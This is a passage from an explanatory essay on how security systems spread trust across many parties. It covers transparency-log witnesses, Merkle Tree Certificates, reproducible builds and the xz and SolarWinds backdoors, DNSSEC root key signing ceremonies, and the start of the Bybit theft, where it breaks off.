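Browser makers can retire a log much more easily than they can remove a certificate authority. They can act quickly, without establishing whether the operator meant any harm, whereas withdrawing trust from Symantec took years and threatened its customers' websites. But the operator of a retired log can usually start again. IPng Networks, for instance, retired a log in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries, and replaced it with a new one. A dishonest operator with a plausible excuse might also lose only one log.

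### How witnesses countersign a log

Auditing finds a broken promise after the fact. Witnesses can stop a split view before anyone relies on it, provided that users' software rejects any root without enough countersignatures. Filippo Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, shows how this works for a public directory of encryption keys. With the eight-certificate log, the steps would be:

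1. A witness has countersigned R6, the root for six certificates, and has kept a copy.
2. The log operator adds two certificates, signs R8 and sends it to the witness with a consistency proof.
3. The witness checks that the first six certificates are unchanged. If they are, it countersigns R8 and keeps that root in place of R6.
4. The operator collects countersignatures from other witnesses until it has enough, then publishes R8 with all of them.
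5. A user's software checks the countersignatures and an inclusion proof before it accepts an entry.

If the operator later asks the same witness to countersign a different root for eight certificates, the witness refuses. Running a witness takes few resources because it stores only one root per log. Collecting the signatures adds less than a second in Valsorda's system.

A k-of-n rule keeps the system running when a witness is offline, but it protects against split views only if the signers users see overlap with those monitors see. If users require k countersignatures and monitors require m, the two sets of signers must share at least k + m − n witnesses. Under a 2-of-3 rule for both, that is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so a split view needs at least one witness to sign both versions, which an honest one will not do. Under a 3-of-10 rule, the sets need not overlap. The operator could show one version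 to witnesses 1 to 3 and the other to witnesses 4 to 6, and all six could sign in good faith. Valsorda's remedy is to give monitors countersignatures from at least eight of the ten, so the two sets share at least one witness.

The directory that Valsorda built requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys is Valsorda's own organisation and also runs the directory, so it could countersign two different versions of the log, then get Google's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other. Both versions would satisfy the rule, even though Google and Mullvad had behaved honestly. Nothing suggests that Geomys has done this. Requiring signatures from both outside witnesses would prevent it, but then the log could not publish new roots while either was offline.

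Witnesses also have a narrow job. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that they do not look at what the entries contain, so they would countersign a log with a false certificate in it. They also would not notice if an entry had been left out.

### Counting independent witnesses

Witnesses on separate machines can still depend on one operator. TrustFabric, a team at Google, designed a small open-source device called the ArmoredWitness and placed 15 of them with trusted custodians around the world. TrustFabric operates the network, and Transparency.dev counts it as the single "reputational unit" behind all 15, so a rule requiring eight of them is less demanding than it sounds. The custodians make it harder to seize the devices or gain control of them by coercion. They offer less protection against TrustFabric itself, although outsiders can rebuild the device's software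 and check its updates in a public log.

Ownership causes the same problem at Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs. Its first production policy names three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent company.

Most other witnesses are not ready for serious use. In April 2026 Google listed one for development and one for staging, a rehearsal for live service, and was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks offers one for testing and one for staging. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs." At least four independent organisations run public witnesses, counting Glasklar, Mullvad and Tillitis as one, but only that group's witnesses are named in a production policy. A k-of-n rule that counted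 owners instead of machines would be hard to satisfy today.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browsers do not require countersignatures from witnesses on today's certificates. They would under Merkle Tree Certificates, the format proposed by O'Brien and colleagues, which replaces the promise to log a certificate with proof that it has been logged. When the bakery asks for a certificate, the authority checks that the bakery controls the domain, as before, then adds an entry to its own log and signs the new root. Outside cosigners check that no earlier entries have been changed or removed, then add their signatures. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a full copy of the log. The bakery's certificate consists of its entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

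Omission in its present form is then impossible, because an authority cannot produce an inclusion proof without putting the entry in a tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) goes further and says that no certificate can exist outside a public tree. But the proof shows only that the entry is in a tree, and only the cosigners can ensure that the tree is public. An authority that now runs its own log could build a private tree for its victims, and the cosigners would have to refuse to sign it.

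The protection therefore depends on how many cosigners a browser requires and who runs them. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets a minimum of two signatures, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror, and says the same minimum will apply in live use. Hiding a false certificate would then require collusion between an authority and one mirror, whereas today it requires an authority and two log operators. The announcement does not specify whether one company may run both the authority and the mirror. Chrome plans to check continuously that mirrors are complete and consistent. Apple's policy includes a three-signature rule, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

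Browser makers and authorities have a more pressing reason to switch because future quantum computers could forge today's signatures, and the replacements are much larger. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a compact signature now. Two SCTs and the authority's signature would add 7,260 bytes to every new connection. Let's Encrypt puts the total for a connection well above 10 kilobytes, enough to make some connections fail. With Merkle Tree Certificates, one signature can cover a whole batch of certificates. Browsers can also download recent roots in advance, and a certificate then needs an inclusion proof but no signatures. In that case, Chrome's servers, not the user's browser, check that mirrors hold the log.

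The format is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. O'Brien and colleagues published their third working-group revision in April 2026, and Chrome's tests use the fourth. In February, Google was testing the certificates on live traffic with Cloudflare, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one. Google plans to invite established log operators to issue the first public certificates in early 2027, and to finalise its requirements for other authorities after that.

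Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare has applied to four of the programmes that decide which certificate authorities browsers and operating systems trust. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Let's Encrypt planned a test service for late 2026 and a production service for 2027. In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to fund the work until the end of 2027.

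## Reproducible builds: checking that a program matches its source code

The browsers, monitors and witnesses that check a public log are programs, and whoever publishes a program can change what it does. Many publishers release their source code, the text that programmers write, so that outsiders can inspect it. For many programs, a compiler must translate this text into machine instructions before a computer can run it. A build is the whole process of turning source code into a file that users can install. Someone who controls the build can add a back door, a hidden way into the user's computer, that appears nowhere in the source code.

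Most people install ready-made programs. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the free operating system Debian, Levsen (2026) points out that nobody, not even the people who build such programs, really knows how well the programs correspond to their source code. A reproducible build lets outsiders check this. Under the definition Levsen uses, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the publisher's file bit for bit. Two people can then compare the hashes of their files without reading any machine instructions.

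### Clean source and an altered build at SolarWinds

In 2020 intruders used the build to attack customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps businesses and government agencies manage their networks. They had hidden a program on a machine that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike reported in January 2021 that the program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the update and released it as usual. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders exploited far fewer of them, including several US government departments. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own offices.

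SolarWinds' programmers could have reviewed every line of source code in their repository without finding the back door. The digital signature did not reveal it either, since it only showed that the file was signed with SolarWinds' key. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the attack as a reason to let independent parties rebuild software. If Orion's build had been reproducible, a second build on a clean machine would have produced a file with a different hash from the released one. But only SolarWinds could have made that second build, because it did not publish Orion's source code.

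### Making two builds come out the same

Two builds of the same source often differ in small ways even when nobody has tampered with either, so their hashes do not match. Levsen names timestamps as the most common cause, followed by build paths.

| Cause | How it changes the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date and time into the program | All builders use one fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
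| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders, and the build packs them in that order | The build sorts the files first |
| Build paths | The program contains the name of the builder's folder, such as /home/ana/work | Builders use the same folder name, or the compiler leaves it out |
| Compiler versions | A newer compiler chooses different machine instructions | The publisher lists the exact versions, and builders install those |
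| Machine settings | The time zone, language or system version ends up in the program | Builders fix the setting, or programmers remove it from the output |

The causes can be hard to find. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates this work, describes inconsistent results for a program called condor. A developer followed a hunch and found that the build was recording the version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on the builder's machine. The project also has a tool that makes a disk behave unpredictably, so that builds that depend on file order fail during testing. When programmers cannot fix a build, Debian can strip some of the differences from the finished file, but it considers this a temporary workaround.

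### Four builders and one mismatch

Suppose the storage firm publishes a program that encrypts customers' files before uploading them. It releases the source code of version 2.1 with a list of the compiler and other tools it used. Three outsiders download the source, confirm that their copies have the same hash, install the listed tools and build the program. The finished programs have the following hashes, again invented and shortened to three characters.

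| Builder | Hash of the program |
|---|---|
| The firm (the file that customers download) | 6e1 |
| A university | c84 |
| A large customer | c84 |
| A rival storage firm | c84 |

The mismatch doesn't show who is at fault, so the university runs diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and lists their differences. If the firm's copy contains "built at 09:10" and the university's has "built at 14:30", the firm forgot to set a fixed timestamp. If the firm's copy has extra instructions that send the encryption key to an unknown address, someone altered its build. It may have been an employee, or an intruder acting without the firm's knowledge.

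If only the rival's hash had differed, the download would have matched the other two outside builds, and the rival would have had reason to inspect its own machine. Matching hashes are weaker evidence if the builders share a vulnerability. All three outsiders could have got c84 because they had installed the same infected compiler.

Customers could automate the check with a 2-of-3 rule: their computers would refuse any download whose hash does not match at least two of the three outside builds. Someone who tampered with the firm's build would then also need to corrupt two of the three outsiders.

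### Bitcoin Core and Debian

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, works much this way. An altered copy could steal its users' money. For each release, several contributors build the program on their own machines with Guix, a tool that recreates the same build environment from a fixed list of components. Each contributor signs a list of the resulting files' hashes with a personal key and adds the signed list to a public repository. The project publishes the program with the hashes and the contributors' signatures. Users decide which contributors they trust and check that those contributors signed the hash of the file they downloaded.

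Windows and macOS complicate this because they expect a further signature that only the holder of a particular certificate can make. The contributors first agree on the hashes of the unsigned programs. The certificate holder then publishes the extra signature separately, and the contributors attach it to their own copies and compare hashes again. This prevents the certificate holder from changing the program while signing it.

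Debian faces a larger task because it distributes tens of thousands of packages, its term for programs and their components. On 9 May 2026 it began refusing to let new packages into "testing", the version that becomes the next stable release, unless an independent service could reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages." Paul Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they cannot fix the problem. According to Levsen, older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

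Levsen's figures from that month cover rebuilds of the files that Debian actually distributes.

| Version of Debian | Packages for ordinary PC processors | Packages that work on any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next release | 97.2% reproduced | 98.3% reproduced |
| Trixie, the stable release | 95.6% reproduced | 91.7% reproduced |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% reproduced | 82.9% reproduced |

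The lower rate for security updates is based on few packages, 15 of which failed for PC processors, but users need to install these updates quickly. Reproducible Builds runs a separate test that builds each forky package twice under deliberately varied conditions, and 95.4 per cent pass. This test helps programmers find fragile builds, but both copies come from the project's own machines. According to the project's May report, only a comparison with the distributed files can reveal a compromised build machine.

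Someone also has to run the rebuilding service. Levsen, who presents Debian's service, asked his audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and urged others to set up their own. He counted five or six such services for Debian.

The figures are lower for Python packages. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases from the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of their rebuilds. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences classed as harmless, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Users who rely on this program must also trust its rules for what counts as harmless.

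Builds can also stop being reproducible with age. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had already reproduced once. The researchers could still build 83 per cent of them, and 94 per cent of those came out identical, or about 78 per cent of the total. Most of the failed builds needed a component that was no longer available. An investigator may therefore be unable to check a suspicious program years later.

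Reproducible builds make it hard for an insider to hide a change to a program, provided that somebody outside rebuilds it, but they do not stop an insider from making the change alone. The rebuild may also come too late for users who have already installed the program. Bitcoin Core does not update itself, so a cautious user can wait for several builders' signatures, whereas the owner of a phone that installs updates overnight cannot. Debian's rule protects people who use "testing", but packages first reach those who run "unstable", its newest version.

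The check works even if everyone at the publisher agrees to alter the build, because outsiders can build the program from its source and compare the results. Insiders who want to add harmful code would do better to put it in the files that outsiders build from.

### The back door in xz

An attacker did this with xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the attacker gained control. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, deciding what went into it and publishing new versions. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful corrections. The second fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

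In 2022 other people, probably invented by the attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the back door's main code to the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz. Nobody expected to be able to read such files, and according to a note that predated Jia Tan's arrival by a long time, many had no source other than the files themselves. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 as an archive, the bundle of source files from which Linux distributions build their packages. The archive contained an altered build script, build-to-host.m4, which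 extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the program. The script was missing from the repository, but this did not look suspicious because release archives normally include extra files generated by packaging tools.

On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, the back door reached the server program for SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The attacker could then run commands on those machines without logging in.

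Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian machine were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version of liblzma, up from 0.299. By then the back door had been in Debian's development versions for about a month, but few stable systems had it.

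Rebuilding the package from the archive would not have exposed the attack. Four honest builders who each made a Debian package from the 5.6.0 archive would have run the same altered script, and could all have got the same hash for a package containing the back door. Signature checks would also have passed, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases.

An outsider could have caught the xz backdoor by taking the repository as it stood at version 5.6.0, running the packaging tools that the maintainer was supposed to use, and comparing the resulting archive with the published one file by file. With the same tools and versions, the legitimate generated files match, but build-to-host.m4 does not. Without regenerating those files, the outsider would have to search for one altered script among many harmless extra files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) proposes either publishing a recipe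 for this step so that others can repeat it, or no longer building from archives that differ from the repository. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests comparing the finished programs. A distribution would build xz once from the maintainer's archive and once from an independently obtained copy of the source, then check that the results are identical. This avoids arguments over which extra files matter, but it would have missed the attack outside a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format Fedora uses). Freund found that the script acted only during such builds, so in any other environment both results would have been clean.

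Since March 2026 Debian has had a service for this earlier step, debaudit, which it says compares source packages with the original project's releases or with their repositories. Finding the right point in a repository can be difficult. The July report from Reproducible Builds covers a study of 2,984 Python packages in which the usual method, looking for a version label, failed for 15 per cent.

Both comparisons would have failed if Jia Tan had also put the altered script in the repository. Someone would then have had to find it by reading the code, and nobody had noticed the disguised test files in the five weeks they were there.

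### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

On 30 March 2024 Debian stopped building packages and reinstalled its build machines, apparently in case the back door had spread to them. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that an infected build machine can be very hard to clean. The attack he described works because programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one.

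1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, insert a secret password that opens any account.
2. The attacker adds a second rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once and installs it.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but anyone who builds it with the installed compiler gets another infected one. Independent builders who all start with that compiler still get matching hashes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

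David A. Wheeler answered with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T the second compiler, and write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. If A is honest and its build is reproducible, then A rebuilds itself exactly:

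$$A(s) = A$$

An infected compiler also passes this check, because it copies its hidden rules into the new file. Wheeler's test therefore starts with T:

$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s), \qquad \text{then check whether } C = A$$

B will not match A byte for byte, because T generates different machine instructions. But B and a clean A come from the same source and should behave the same way, so they should produce identical files when each compiles s. C should then equal A. If A contains Thompson's rules and T does not, B and C are both clean, and C differs from A. Wheeler tested the widely used compiler GCC this way, using an Intel compiler as T, and got an exact match. The test also exposed a small compiler that a researcher had deliberately infected.

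T must compile s correctly and contain no hidden rule that affects the compilers in the test, but it may be slow or have unrelated faults. The compiler's build has to be reproducible, and s must be the source from which A was supposedly built. The machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. A tester can repeat the test with several unrelated compilers, and an attacker would then have to infect all of them. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s to rule out a back door written there openly.

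Guix addresses the same problem by starting from less ready-made software. In 2023 its developers announced that they could build their collection of more than 22,000 packages up from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand. The process still needs a working Linux kernel and some ready-made software to run the builds.

### Public logs of software releases

A publisher whose official download matches its source can still send one customer a different file, the software equivalent of a split view. The altered file can carry a valid signature, and outsiders who rebuild the official version won't see it.

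Google runs the Go checksum database, a transparency log that holds a hash of the source code for each public version of a library (a reusable piece of code) written in the programming language Go. When a programmer's computer downloads a version it has not used before, Go's tools by default look up the hash, check the log's proofs and stop with an error if the download does not match. The library's author cannot give one programmer different code under the same version number without triggering that error.

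The version that everyone receives may still be harmful. In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a Go library whose name imitated that of BoltDB, a popular database library. The imitation's author had published a version with a back door in 2021, waited until Google's download service stored a copy, and then replaced the code in the public repository with a clean version. For more than three years, people who read the repository saw harmless code while Go's tools could still deliver the stored copy. The database of hashes worked as designed, since the stored copy matched the hash on record. As with xz, reviewers needed to compare the code they read with the code that programmers received.

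Sigstore, a free signing service, records who signed a software release. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer signs the release with a temporary key, and a public log records the signature. Developers therefore have no long-term key for a thief to steal, and they can watch the log for signatures they did not make. But Jia Tan could have signed the malicious xz 5.6.0 release through Sigstore under that name, and the log would have recorded the signature accurately.

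Levsen's list of future work includes publishing rebuilders' results in transparency logs and comparing them there. A user's computer could then refuse a package until enough independent rebuilders had reported the same hash.

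## The signing ceremonies for the internet's root key

Users of Bitcoin Core can wait for several builders' signatures before they trust a release. The domain name system, which turns names such as example.nl into the numerical addresses of servers, has a single key at the top. Its designers therefore required several people to act together before that key can sign anything.

The key protects the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .nl. Verisign, an American company, signs this list every day with a working key that it changes each quarter. The root key signs only a small set of public keys, including Verisign's. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, hold a copy of the public root key, and those that check signatures accept any data whose signatures lead back to it. Someone who misused the root key could approve their own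 working key, sign a false list with it and, if they could get that list to their victims, for instance by intercepting traffic, direct every lookup under .nl to their own servers. They would not need any key to deceive resolvers that do not check signatures.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key using ICANN's staff and buildings, as part of the duties known as IANA.

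### An afternoon in El Segundo

IANA usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, alternating between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records one that began in El Segundo at 1 p.m. on 12 August 2026 and was scheduled to last four hours. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) contains the rules on who must attend.

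| Barrier | People needed to pass it |
|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Safes | One safe controller from each of two pairs |
| Deposit boxes and signing device | Three of seven crypto officers |

A signing ceremony requires at least seven people. The crypto officers among them are volunteers from the internet community with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers. In 2020, three of the officers for the Culpeper site lived in the United States and four lived abroad.

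A ceremony runs roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, the administrator and the witness open the safe room, and the two safe controllers open the safes.
3. Three crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes with metal keys and take their smart cards out of sealed bags.
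4. The administrator loads Verisign's file onto a computer that has no network connection. Staff confirm the file's hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
5. The officers insert their cards one at a time and enter a PIN. This activates a hardware security module, a sealed device that stores the root key and signs with it internally.
6. The device signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that neighbouring ones overlap.
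7. Staff send the signatures to Verisign, which checks them against the public root key.

A published script sets out every step. IANA's head explained in the presentation *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that participants may depart from the script if they witness and record the departure, which they call an exception. Exceptions are common, and a crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America, described one ceremony as the first in two years without any.

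Anyone can watch the ceremony on live video, and participants can interrupt it. After the August ceremony, IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system and the logs of each signing run. An independent accounting firm also audits the operation every year. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. In an audit, an exception is a failed control, not a departure from the script. PTI pays for the audit, and its management decides how to correct any failings, with the auditor's advice.

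### Who could misuse the key

No single person can reach the root key. A crypto officer's metal key opens one box inside a locked safe, in a room the officer cannot enter alone. An administrator, a witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers from the same site would all have to cooperate to misuse the root key by the normal route.

PTI also keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and seven further outsiders around the world hold parts of the key that decrypts them. Any five of these outsiders could restore the root key with the help of three insiders who can reach a backup.

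PTI estimates that the chance of finding a group willing to collude in any of these ways is less than one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of the trusted people are dishonest. But the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. The administrator, the witness and the two safe controllers may all work for ICANN or PTI, and an employer can put pressure on all four at once.

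The crypto officers, who are outsiders, also could not physically stop everyone at ICANN and PTI from breaking the rules if they all agreed to do so. Each officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box, while the smart card inside the box stays in ICANN's building. Staff can drill open a box, and Davies mentions that they had already done so with the boxes of two officers who resigned.

They might notice afterwards, if they found a drilled lock or a broken seal. Davies says the main danger the system guards against is undetected access, since ICANN can replace a key it knows someone has misused. PTI says it can publish an emergency replacement within 48 hours, but resolvers must then adopt it. Those that update automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key. Until a resolver drops the old key, it will accept the attacker's signatures.

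### The jammed safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before Ceremony 40, staff in El Segundo were upgrading the locks on the safes. One safe would not open because its bolt did not move, although the lock indicated that the combination was correct. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced the first postponement in ten years of ceremonies.

Staff were unsure at first whether the safe's lock had failed or a colleague had misdialled. They also worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling out the lock, and set off some of the safe's defences against burglars. The ceremony took place four days late, and IANA later made its maintenance procedures more transparent.

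This exception did little to weaken the constraint on ICANN. ICANN announced the fault, and the crypto officers still had to attend before anyone could use the root key. The incident also showed that a safe can keep its owner out for about 20 hours, even when the owner hires a professional and has no need for secrecy.

### Staff stand in for the keyholders

The next ceremony, planned for Culpeper on 23 April 2020, had to produce the signatures for July to September. By March the pandemic was making travel difficult. IANA had designed both sites so that, in a disaster, staff could hold a ceremony without the crypto officers. But Davies conceded that month in *Root KSK Updates* that nobody had properly defined what would trigger such a ceremony.

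ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options:

- Hold the ceremony as planned.
- Choose another date and use only crypto officers living in the United States.
- Hold it in El Segundo with staff from the Los Angeles area.
- Stop signing the root zone, and try to persuade the operators of resolvers everywhere to switch off their checks before the existing signatures ran out in July.

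Davies had told network operators in March that IANA was focusing on the staff-only plan. Staff would get three officers' cards by borrowing the keys to their boxes or drilling the boxes open. Replying on the same mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

ICANN chose the staff-only plan but did not drill open the safe deposit boxes. Four crypto officers each entrusted their credentials to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. On 23 April, seven people, all from ICANN or PTI, carried out the ceremony in El Segundo. The officers followed it over a private video link and could interrupt, and the public could watch the usual stream. The device signed nine months of key sets instead of three, and ICANN held the later ones to release to Verisign one quarter at a time.

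The threshold of three cards out of seven still applied, but the signing device cannot detect whether a card's owner or a stand-in is using it. That afternoon, everyone needed to use the root key worked for the organisations that the threshold was supposed to bind. The officers had consented, which matters, and the credentials were split among four people so that no one employee held enough of them. But an officer who has given up a credential can only protest at what happens next. Refusing to give it up would not have been decisive either, because the plan allowed for drilling.

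Signing in advance also weakened the outsiders' position. Normally ICANN needs their cooperation every quarter, so if they lost confidence in ICANN, they could withhold their keys and force it to negotiate or publicly break into the boxes. With nine months of signatures in its safes, ICANN could have ignored them for much longer. The stockpile was a security risk too. Each signature approves particular working keys, and a thief who obtained a future signature and the matching private key could have used them once the signature became valid.

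IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the next ceremony, in February 2021, covered another nine months. Quarterly signing resumed that October. Face-to-face ceremonies returned in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. There is no sign that anyone misused the key during the pandemic, and ICANN was open about what it was doing. Still, the episode showed that ICANN could run a ceremony without outsiders in the room. The 2025 practice statement allows departures from procedural and technical controls in a disaster if management consents and staff document and announce them, but it does not require the crypto officers to agree.

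### The new root key of October 2026

ICANN had meant to replace the root key every three years after the first replacement in October 2018, but the second came eight years later. The pandemic interrupted the preparations. IANA then generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the signing devices were nearing the end of their life. It generated the present key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

The new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use, which gave resolvers time to adopt it and outsiders time to object. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the key by July 2026. The August ceremony prepared signatures for the change and for reversing it if too many resolvers failed.

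KSK-2024 replaced the old root key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports of problems on some systems and was still assessing them. It can return to the old key until it revokes that key, which it plans to do on 11 January 2027. Staff are due to delete the old key in April 2027 and generate the next one a day later.

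### The list and the rulebook

The ceremony signs the keys that protect the root zone, but it does not check the zone's contents. PTI validates requests to change the zone, and Verisign makes the changes and signs the result. If PTI approved the wrong servers for .nl, by mistake or under pressure, Verisign's signature on the altered zone would still be valid, and no crypto officer would have had a chance to object. Verisign could also sign a false zone by itself, using a working key approved at the last ceremony. PTI bars anyone with a role in access to the root key from having a role in access to Verisign's key, but a dishonest group at Verisign would not need the root key.

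The ceremony also does not bind ICANN to its own procedure. A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives can amend the practice statement. The committee alone decides whether an amendment is material, and it doesn't have to give notice of those it considers immaterial. Urgent security amendments take effect as soon as the committee publishes them. On 6 April 2020, it changed the statement to permit the staff-only ceremony, which took place 17 days later. ICANN consulted the crypto officers, its auditor and several mailing lists, but noted that it had no formal duty to seek public comment. The rule requiring three outsiders is therefore as vulnerable as the Polish two-thirds rule, which a simple majority could amend.

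The U.S. Department of Commerce once had more influence over the text. The original version, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), described key management "in accordance with the specific requirements of the U.S. Department of Commerce." The 2025 edition omits those words from the corresponding passage.

### Nine signatures in an afternoon

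Such an elaborate procedure is practical because the root key is used so little. It normally signs nine key sets a quarter, or 36 a year, and Verisign signs the daily changes with its working key. Seven people working for four hours is 28 person-hours, or about three per key set, not counting travel, auditors and planning that starts six months ahead. The signatures also last long enough to allow for delays. IANA must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, so the four-day delay from the jammed safe caused no interruption.

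Few other systems could wait that long. Let's Encrypt issues more than three million certificates a day, which would require over 330,000 daily ceremonies at nine signatures each. Larger batches would reduce the number of ceremonies, and a computer could easily sign a million entries in one session. But people cannot read a million entries in an afternoon, so they would have to compare one hash for the whole batch and trust whoever had prepared it.

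## The Bybit theft: approvers who could not see what they signed

Staff at a root key ceremony confirm the file's hash through a separate channel before anyone signs, but the people who approved large transfers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit relied on a web page to show them what they were signing. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets, and thieves took about $1.5 billion without stealing a key or forging a signature.

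### A wallet that needed three signatures

Exchanges keep some of their money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, so they can pay customers quickly. They keep the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. Bybit's cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, and it held 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency. A company called Safe supplied the contract and the website for using it. The contract released money only with at least three signatures. Each signer had a Ledger, a pocket-sized signing device, according to Blockstream's *What the Bybit Exploit Reveals About Enterprise Custody*.

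Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe how a transfer normally works:

1. One signer enters the transfer on Safe's website and signs it.
2. Safe's server stores the proposal and shows it to the other signers.
3. The others read it on the website and sign it on their own devices.
4. Once there are three signatures, anyone can send the transaction to Ethereum, where the contract checks the signatures and carries it out.

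The keys were separate, but all the signers depended on one website to tell them what they were signing.

### The altered web page

The attackers began with Safe. They compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens, temporary credentials that let them bypass Safe's login checks, according to a Safe statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia, a security company investigating for Bybit, found no intrusion into the exchange's own systems. The malicious code had probably been on Safe's website since 19 February, two days before the theft.

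For most users the website worked as usual. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the code swapped in different details, sent those to the signer's device, and put the original details back once the device had signed.

| Field | Transfer on the web page | Message sent for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | The intended sum | Zero |
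| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |

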